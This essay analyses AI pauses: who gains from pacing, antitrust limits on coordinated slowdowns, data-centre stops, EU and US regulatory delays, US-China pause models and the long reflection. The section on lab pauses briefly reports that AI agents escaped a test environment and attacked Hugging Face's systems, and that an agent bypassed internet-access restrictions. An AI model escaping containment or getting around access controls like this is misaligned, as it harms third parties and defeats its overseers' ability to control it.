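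Revenue thresholds also put companies just above them at a disadvantage. Many compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to revenue, so these companies pay far more for each dollar they earn than Anthropic does. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of $65 billion in revenue but would be 40% of $500 million. No law requires an evaluator at that price, and a smaller developer would have less to evaluate. Companies just above the threshold are also among the most likely to challenge the leaders. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing duties in as revenue grows.

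Start-ups below the threshold also complain, disputing the claim that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*). Contracts are one way the burden could reach them. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, advises businesses that use frontier models to check their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting duties. Under such a contract, a start-up with $2 million in revenue may have to keep records for its supplier that no law requires.

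The objection that pacing entrenches incumbents is therefore weakest when applied to very small companies and strongest when applied to medium-sized ones. Amodei's answer works for pacing that moves with the frontier, but less well for a fixed threshold that challengers will eventually cross.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The main companies have already tried pausing on their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training.

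In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access.

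Customers could keep paying for ChatGPT and Claude during these pauses, and OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after the August hold ended. The August pause lasted two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month lag, so it was too short and too narrow to show whether a long stop would let challengers catch up. It does show that a leading company will sometimes stop alone when its own systems have gone badly wrong.

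Stopping alone as a precaution is harder. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. In a July statement, senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees about the payoffs, arguing that companies have a strong incentive to fix dangerous models themselves because customers won't buy them. This is plausible when a model endangers the customer, but less so when the victim is a third party such as Hugging Face.

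### What rivals may agree on

If companies can't slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. Courts judge other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

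Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development. They might, for example, agree that a model able to break into software unaided must pass certain tests before anyone develops it further. A court could see such an agreement as a limit on output. Holland & Knight contrasts it with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view very differently. A safety motive may not be enough to justify limiting output, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

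Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They say progress would be "slower than competition would otherwise produce", so they measure their loss against the pace of an unrestrained race. Someone who thinks the race exposes outsiders to risks they never accepted would reject that baseline.

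The subscribers still have a serious point about who gains. Suppose two AI companies each take in $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both halve their training budgets and keep their customers, each company's profit doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. The leaders would then gain from pacing until challengers took enough of their customers. Amodei's claim that pacing hurts the leaders depends on how soon that happens.

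Lawyers disagree about how a court should treat an agreement among AI labs to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made their position harder to defend by stressing slowness, when they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. Collaborations that begin innocently can still break competition law. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

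Felstead warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). But Law360 reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

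Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption for collaboration on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance. The two agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop models.

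Competitors have had no general guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* described the agencies as still updating the guidelines, which date from 2000. In November 2026, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* was still discussing whether existing law is enough.

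Rival developers can currently share information about security threats and testing methods with fairly little legal risk, and each can slow down alone, but agreeing on a pace is much riskier. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American policy could make more room for joint testing and pooled resources without giving up its core principles. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common standards may be lawful in the European Union if they don't impede other companies' entry or expansion. This condition is sensible because, as AI Central points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor may release its model.

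Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by asking a government to order the slowdown, since American law generally lets rivals lobby together. The government would then decide whom the order covers, and challengers could argue their case in public.

### Stops on new data centres

Unlike a stop on training, a stop on new computing capacity can let leading developers keep running the machines they already have. In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid but exempted sites that supply their own power.

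Suppose a region has data centres with 1,000 megawatts of capacity, and owners rent out each kilowatt for $150 a month, just enough to cover the cost of building more. If demand grows and there is no pause, developers build more and the rent stays near $150. With a pause, customers bid against one another for the existing capacity until the rent reaches, say, $200. The owners then collect an extra $50 million a month, or $600 million a year, without adding any capacity. Anyone who buys a connected site at that point will pay a price that reflects the higher rent, and so will have a reason to oppose ending the pause, like the later owners of New York's taxi medallions.

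An exemption for self-powered sites limits this gain. If generating power on site adds $40 to the monthly cost of a kilowatt, new sites become worthwhile once the rent reaches $190, so the rent won't stay much above that. The owners of connected sites then gain $480 million a year instead of $600 million. But only a company that can finance a power station as well as a data centre can use the exemption, so it gives the richest builders a new advantage.

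Frontier developers do not always gain from a stop to data centre construction. A lab that rents its computers must pay the higher price when its contract ends, and one that had planned to double its capacity loses more than a small company that needed only a few machines. A leader that owns large connected sites, or has locked in low rents for years, gains on both kinds of rival. Local stops create less scarcity than national ones because companies can build elsewhere. Building elsewhere becomes more expensive if many places adopt limits, as voters did in nearly all recent local ballot measures on data centres.

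### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products like medical devices. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

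In this case, the duties would have come into force if lawmakers had done nothing, so lawmakers had to act to postpone them and keep things as they were for companies.

The delay can also affect developers after it ends because of how the Act treats systems already on the market. Under Article 111 as first enacted, the high-risk duties apply to a system sold before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission's proposal for the amending law tied the 2026 cut-off to the new, later start dates.

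Under those terms, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the duties, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply at once. If compliance costs €400,000 and the competitor has 200 customers, it must recover €2,000 from each. Companies therefore have a reason to rush to release products before the deadline. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to and gained little from it.

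The exemption is less valuable for AI than it would be for a bridge or a boiler. A company that wants to rebuild its hiring tool around a much better model may have to change the design significantly and so lose the exemption. If it keeps the old design, competitors may overtake it. Some employers may also prefer a tool that meets the new standard, because they fear complaints from rejected applicants. The exemption probably helps developers most where customers rarely change their software.

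Frontier developers gain less from this postponement than sellers of high-risk products do. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, though Article 111 gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Huijts notes that models a company uses only for internal research generally fall outside the Act, so the delay makes little difference to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

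### Attempts to block state laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a general AI law that could be postponed, so companies and their allies in Washington have tried to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

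In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the override. In July, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting state rules (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

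Supporters say that fifty sets of rules hurt small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this argument at a Washington panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He is probably right about broad laws that cover every business using AI, since a small company has to read the same fifty statutes as a large one. But his argument applies poorly to laws aimed at the frontier. A Utah bill used the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and reserved its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*). Small companies gained little from its defeat, because it would almost never have covered them.

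The effects of a ban on state laws also depend on what replaces them. If Congress sets a national standard at the same time, companies follow one set of rules instead of many. If it bans state laws and promises a standard later, developers work under neither while Congress decides, and they can benefit from any further delay. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

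Democrats then took control of both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Later that month, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed turning its ban into a minimum standard, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

Until Congress acts, state laws will continue to take effect. California's law has applied to large developers since January 2026, New York's begins in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Companies that want a single national rule therefore lose from deadlock in Congress, even though deadlock would have benefited them before any state had acted.

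## AI pauses between states: who keeps a lead

A government that makes its own AI developers pause may let foreign ones catch up. One country's safety rules can slow all of its leading companies, but they don't bind a developer abroad unless that developer's government agrees to them. For now, this problem mainly concerns the United States and China.

### Shares of compute and frontier models

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's figures, says the US received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

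Europe has very little compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) uses slightly different estimates of 75% for the US, 15% for China and below 5% for the European Union. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% in 2031.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether researchers count the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. These companies also rent chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that those made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, when the US began restricting such rentals.

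The US and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China but that Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the think tank would expect the American lead to be about 13 months if Chinese companies did not train on the outputs of American models. China has rejected accusations that its developers do this maliciously.

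### How long a leader can stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Let *a* be the progress it makes each month by itself, *G* the gap between the two countries, and δ the share of that gap that diffusion closes in a month. In the simplest version of the model:

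- follower's progress in a month = *a* + δ*G*
- months needed to catch a halted leader = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

Suppose a follower is 30 points behind the leader, and each month it gains 1 point from its own research and closes 13% of the gap through diffusion. It starts out gaining 4.9 points a month, so it is about six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower is still about 10 points behind after six months and needs about 12 months in total to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. Gan's full calibration, in which better models also speed up research, gives the same 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind.

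If both countries pause, neither trains a better model and the gap between them stays the same, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times as much compute to do research twice as fast. After two years, the follower could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. If it then broke the agreement, it could catch the leader in 5.74 months.

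This gives the leader less time to notice a breach and respond. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if the other responds too late and 1.0 if the other responds in time. It gains nothing by breaking the agreement if the chance of a timely response is at least about 32%. Inspectors can reach that figure at fairly low cost when they have 12 months, but they need to work more than twice as intensively when they have 5.74 months. From month 18.9 onwards, the inspections would cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

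### Who gains from a mutual pause

Both countries gain equally in Gan's main example because he assumes that each would have half the control over the future if they raced, and that a pause preserves that split. He also tries unequal shares. The gains in the table follow from his payoffs and exclude the cost of inspections.

| Follower's share of control | Follower's gain from a pause | Leader's gain from a pause | Last month in which the agreement holds |
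|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.56 | 1.44 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 18.9 |
| 45% | 1.44 | 1.56 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 1.38 | 1.62 | 2.9 |

A pause that preserves an unequal division benefits the leader more. It is also harder to maintain, because the follower has less to lose if the agreement collapses and more to gain by breaking it.

In Gan's calibration, even if the follower overtook the leader during a three-year pause, the leader would restart and still be first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. This is because the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally good models. The shrinking response time matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

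If compute stopped growing, the response time would stop shrinking, but the American share of compute would also stay at roughly 70%. If both countries keep building, that share will rise as long as American compute grows faster than everyone else's.

All these dates depend on assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgement. He also chose the payoffs, and he writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. His assumption about compute is closer to the evidence, since Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds only slightly slower growth. A country can keep the same visible lead while its time to respond shrinks, and this general point is more reliable than any of the dates.

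### When a country would choose to pause

Many people who want a pause doubt that a government would ever choose one, because countries seem to have the same incentive to race as AI companies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether governments would pause depends on how bad they think losing control of superintelligence would be. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The countries' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of a catastrophe and how uncertain they are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

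A simplified example shows how the severity of a catastrophe can change a country's decision. Suppose one country pauses and the other has to decide whether to do the same. For the country deciding, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.

| Country | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning if it races alone, barring a catastrophe | Cost of catastrophe above which it should pause |
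|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 80% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Clear follower | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Near equal | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |

The leader should pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be only mildly bad, since it will probably win anyway. The follower should pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least one and a half times as bad as winning would be good. If both think a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

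The paper describes three other outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause. In "Preemption", both race, which is most likely when they are nearly equal. In "Trust", each would pause if it were sure the other would too, so diplomacy can lead both to pause.

Making defeat less harmful also encourages a pause. If the loser in the example got 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shared the benefits, nearly equal states should pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 0.4 instead of 1.8. A promise to share AI's benefits could therefore make a pause more attractive as well as fairer.

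Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is little evidence of what China's leaders believe, and the US government may care more about China than about such polls. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

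### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the US and China pause together. In its scenario, Plan A, an agreement between them delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, then use systems at that level to work on safety before going further in about 2040.

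Developers would also have to publish their training methods. Together, these rules would let the follower reach the ceiling too, so the American lead in models would mostly disappear, though the lead in chips might not.

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept because, in the scenario, the US has a large lead by 2029 that its extra compute will widen. Astral Codex Ten likewise argues that China is losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This is compatible with Gan's result, in which a follower with a small share gains less from a pause. A follower has more reason to want an agreement that closes the gap than one that preserves it.

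But China may not think it is losing. It leads the US in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and its leaders may doubt that a gap of a few months in AI would decide everything. If China caught up, the US would have more reason to want a deal and China would have less. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading AI companies, which stand to gain the most power without a deal, to oppose one strongly.

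Plan A could make its own pause harder to maintain by making the two countries more alike. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of a pause. At the model's baseline inspection cost, the two could not begin an agreement, but halving that cost would make one possible. A five-year pause between near equals would therefore need much lower inspection costs or some other source of restraint.

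The scenario's other source of restraint is the threat that each country would lose the compute it had built since signing if the agreement collapsed. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them, so each side would destroy its own machines first. The fallback is therefore roughly the compute each country had before the deal, which favours the US, but China would keep whatever it had learned from published American research.

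### How Plan A would settle disagreements

Critics object that Plan A explains how each country could watch and punish the other but has almost no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, governments ban a training method if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Suppose the United States thinks a new method is dangerous and China thinks it is safe and profitable. A vote between the two can't break the tie, and neither is likely to let smaller countries break it. They would have to bargain while each could cripple an important part of the other's economy, and the country that depended less on AI would have the stronger threat.

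The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They think openness about research and the threat to destroy compute would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an uncontrolled race, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to sign, because weighting votes by bargaining power gives the strongest countries most of the control over every later rule.

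Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if inspections worked, they would not give either country a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power changed. The AI Futures Project does not expect the deal to last forever. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

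### Freezing, sharing or widening the lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the US and China would stop work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. Among other limits, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about six times that amount to train, so the ban would bind Chinese developers as well as American ones. Companies could keep offering existing models that were safe, but the US could no longer use its extra compute to pull further ahead. MIRI's researchers list the loss of the American lead among the downsides of their proposal, along with lost benefits from AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

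Anthropic has argued for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months instead. A lead that long would let American developers slow down for safety work with less fear that China would overtake them. But it would be hard to maintain while China can learn quickly from American models. In the simplest version of Gan's model, if diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month, a follower that keeps pace can't stay more than about eight months behind. A wider gap would give it so much to copy that it would advance faster than the leader. A lasting 12-month lead requires diffusion below about 8% a month, and a 24-month lead below about 4%.

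The Institute for Progress's estimate suggests that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might achieve the lower end of Anthropic's range, but probably not the upper end. A larger lead would also give China more reason to refuse an agreement that preserved that lead. Gan's model therefore supports Anthropic's strategy much more as a way to let the US slow down alone than as preparation for a treaty.

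### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already gives countries different rights according to what they had achieved by a certain date. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China's first test came little more than two years before the deadline. Every other member had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

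The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. In return, Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The ban applied at once, but the duty to negotiate had no deadline. The nuclear-weapon states could therefore postpone disarmament while keeping their privileged position.

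The other members had one good opportunity to change this. The treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. They also adopted new disarmament principles and stronger reviews, and called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Countries signed a test ban treaty that year, but it has never come into force. If members had extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty for only ten years, the nuclear powers would have needed their agreement again in 2005.

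India refused to join, arguing that the treaty protected the weapons of countries that had tested early and did little to make them disarm. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty can't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state unless members amend it. Having tested before that date is not a moral reason for a country to keep a special status.

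The treaty's defenders can accept this criticism and still think most members gain. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow contributed more to this than Article VI did.

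An AI treaty with a similar cut-off might be harder to defend, because frontier AI is a source of income as well as power. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons did not lose a large industry by doing so. If an agreement reserved the best models for countries that already had them, the others might have to buy them for decades. Regular renewal would give the countries without them a chance to demand better terms, but it would also make the agreement less secure.

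### Countries without frontier developers

Plan A gives other countries a lesser role. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with something less than a real vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of AI wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls including them a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no other country can do much with AI by itself.

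Rodriguez and Cox describe a somewhat larger role. The agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and each would regulate its own companies. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out another principle, that companies in several countries should reach comparable capabilities. If this happened, Europe could gain more from Plan A than from a freeze that left it without a frontier developer.

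Some of these countries have more influence than their share of compute suggests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A pause that depended on controlling the chip supply would need Taiwan's cooperation. Astral Codex Ten assumes this would be easy, because it counts the relevant places outside the US and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". But a government that knew the treaty depended on it might ask for much more than observer status.

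A country's position in the AI supply chain doesn't always give its government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four positions, while its companies hold one. Vietnam can regulate a foreign-owned chip-testing plant within its borders, but the owner could move future work elsewhere. Switzerland has some authority over its companies, but much of their production takes place abroad.

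Countries could also try to catch up together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers" outside the US and China could probably build frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in these countries. But many of those researchers now work in the US, and the bridge powers would probably need much more investment to keep up.

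They would be joining an increasingly concentrated market. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates from announced plans that the US will have 73% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2030, measured by power, up from 67% in 2024. As with smaller companies, a pause only at the frontier would help the bridge powers catch up, while a ban on new data centres or large training runs would shut them out.

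Countries with no prospect of building frontier AI can benefit from a pause because, like the girl in Azerbaijan in Bostrom's example, they share the danger of a race. They may reasonably prefer a treaty that favours the US and China to no treaty. This weakens their bargaining position, because the two leaders can offer them little and still expect them to accept.

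## The long reflection and the distribution of power while it lasts

An AI treaty that lasted ten years would leave larger questions open, such as who should own the resources of the solar system and whether AI systems should vote. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed deliberately postponing such questions during a "long reflection." Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then avoid irreversible decisions while people worked out what sort of future to aim for. Meanwhile, some people would still own the land and the companies and command the armies. If they also had the most say at the end, the delay would have settled much of what Ord and MacAskill wanted to leave open.

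### Which decisions would wait

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord placed the long reflection between a stage of reducing the risk of catastrophe to a very low level and a stage of building the future that people had chosen. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

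MacAskill asks for less in his recent essays. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), part of his series *Better Futures*, he picks out a few decisions that could be hard to reverse. He would delay large-scale mining and settlement of space, because a country or company that captured much of the sun's energy could outgrow all the others without a war. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A ban might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, but he expects that the world probably won't delay the rush into space. MacAskill would also make major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renewed them, perhaps after 20 years. He thinks this makes most sense for the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI. He would slow AI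 development too, if governments could agree on how.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces the idea of a viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Wealth, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe would help people with almost any aim, much as a good education helps a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. The long reflection is one version. Another is a "grand bargain" that would divide the universe's resources among people with different values, which might not require a long wait.

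### Who would govern in the meantime

MacAskill does not say in *Viatopia* who would govern. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he worries that whoever builds superintelligence could become something like a world government, because the builders have to decide whom it obeys. He would prefer a project run by several countries, or by one country that spreads power widely among its companies and institutions. He thinks a leading country could gain from sharing, since a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

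MacAskill also gives an argument for concentrating power. Suppose a good future requires two good decisions. If two independent bodies make one decision each, and each has a 60% chance of deciding well, both will do so 36% of the time. A single ruler who has a 50% chance of getting both right, and otherwise gets both wrong, is worse at each decision but more likely to produce the good future. MacAskill warns against acting on this argument, partly because people who gain power for noble ends should doubt that they will use it nobly. The warning matters more in a long reflection, since a bad ruler could stay in office for centuries.

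In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) find a related problem in MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a viatopia to have at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching 50%, while democracy was certain to reach 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it is the only route to a viatopia. MacAskill could avoid this result by treating the threshold as a label rather than a target.

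Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticized an earlier book by MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empires and keep many cultures alive. His later essays discuss such institutions at length, though mainly as safeguards for the next few decades.

### Life during a long wait

Robin Hanson, an economist, called the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". Many small choices about where to live, what to make and whom to copy add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would need far more control over people's lives than to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thought it could fairly be called a world government. People might grow so used to a static world that they saw it as ideal, and if any small group could veto its end, it might never end. The veto would most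 benefit whoever was doing well in the static world, just as a unanimity rule on the town council would help the farm if the water charge was already low.

Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 350 times as large after 200 years. If people want to finish reflecting before radical change arrives, they must prevent even modest growth. That would be hardest on the poor. At 2% growth, a family living on $5,000 a year could reach $10,000 in about 35 years without anyone else losing income. In an economy of fixed size, it could get there only if other people gave up $5,000 a year, and they would try hard to keep it.

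Limits on population could have a similar effect. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggested that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could dominate the rest. Such rules would give rich countries a reason to turn away immigrants, and moving to a rich country is one of the surest ways for a poor person to earn more.

Defenders can reply that a long reflection would rule out only irreversible steps, and that people on Earth could go on trading and growing richer. Goldstein and Salib consider this milder version but ask how it would differ from what liberal societies already do through elections, markets and public debate. They also consider asking a superintelligent AI to do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. Holdings would hardly change in that time, but people would still have to decide whether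 to follow the AI's advice, and whoever controlled the AI would have chosen the question.

### The ratification argument

To ratify a distribution of power, in the sense used here, is to make it permanent without ever having decided that it should be. The distributive case against waiting then has four premises:

1. Someone controls resources during the wait.
2. Those holdings last or grow.
3. The final decision will give people weight in proportion to their holdings.
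4. Nothing that happens during the wait will stop the holdings from lasting or from counting.

If all four are true, waiting ratifies today's distribution. They are not all equally plausible.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

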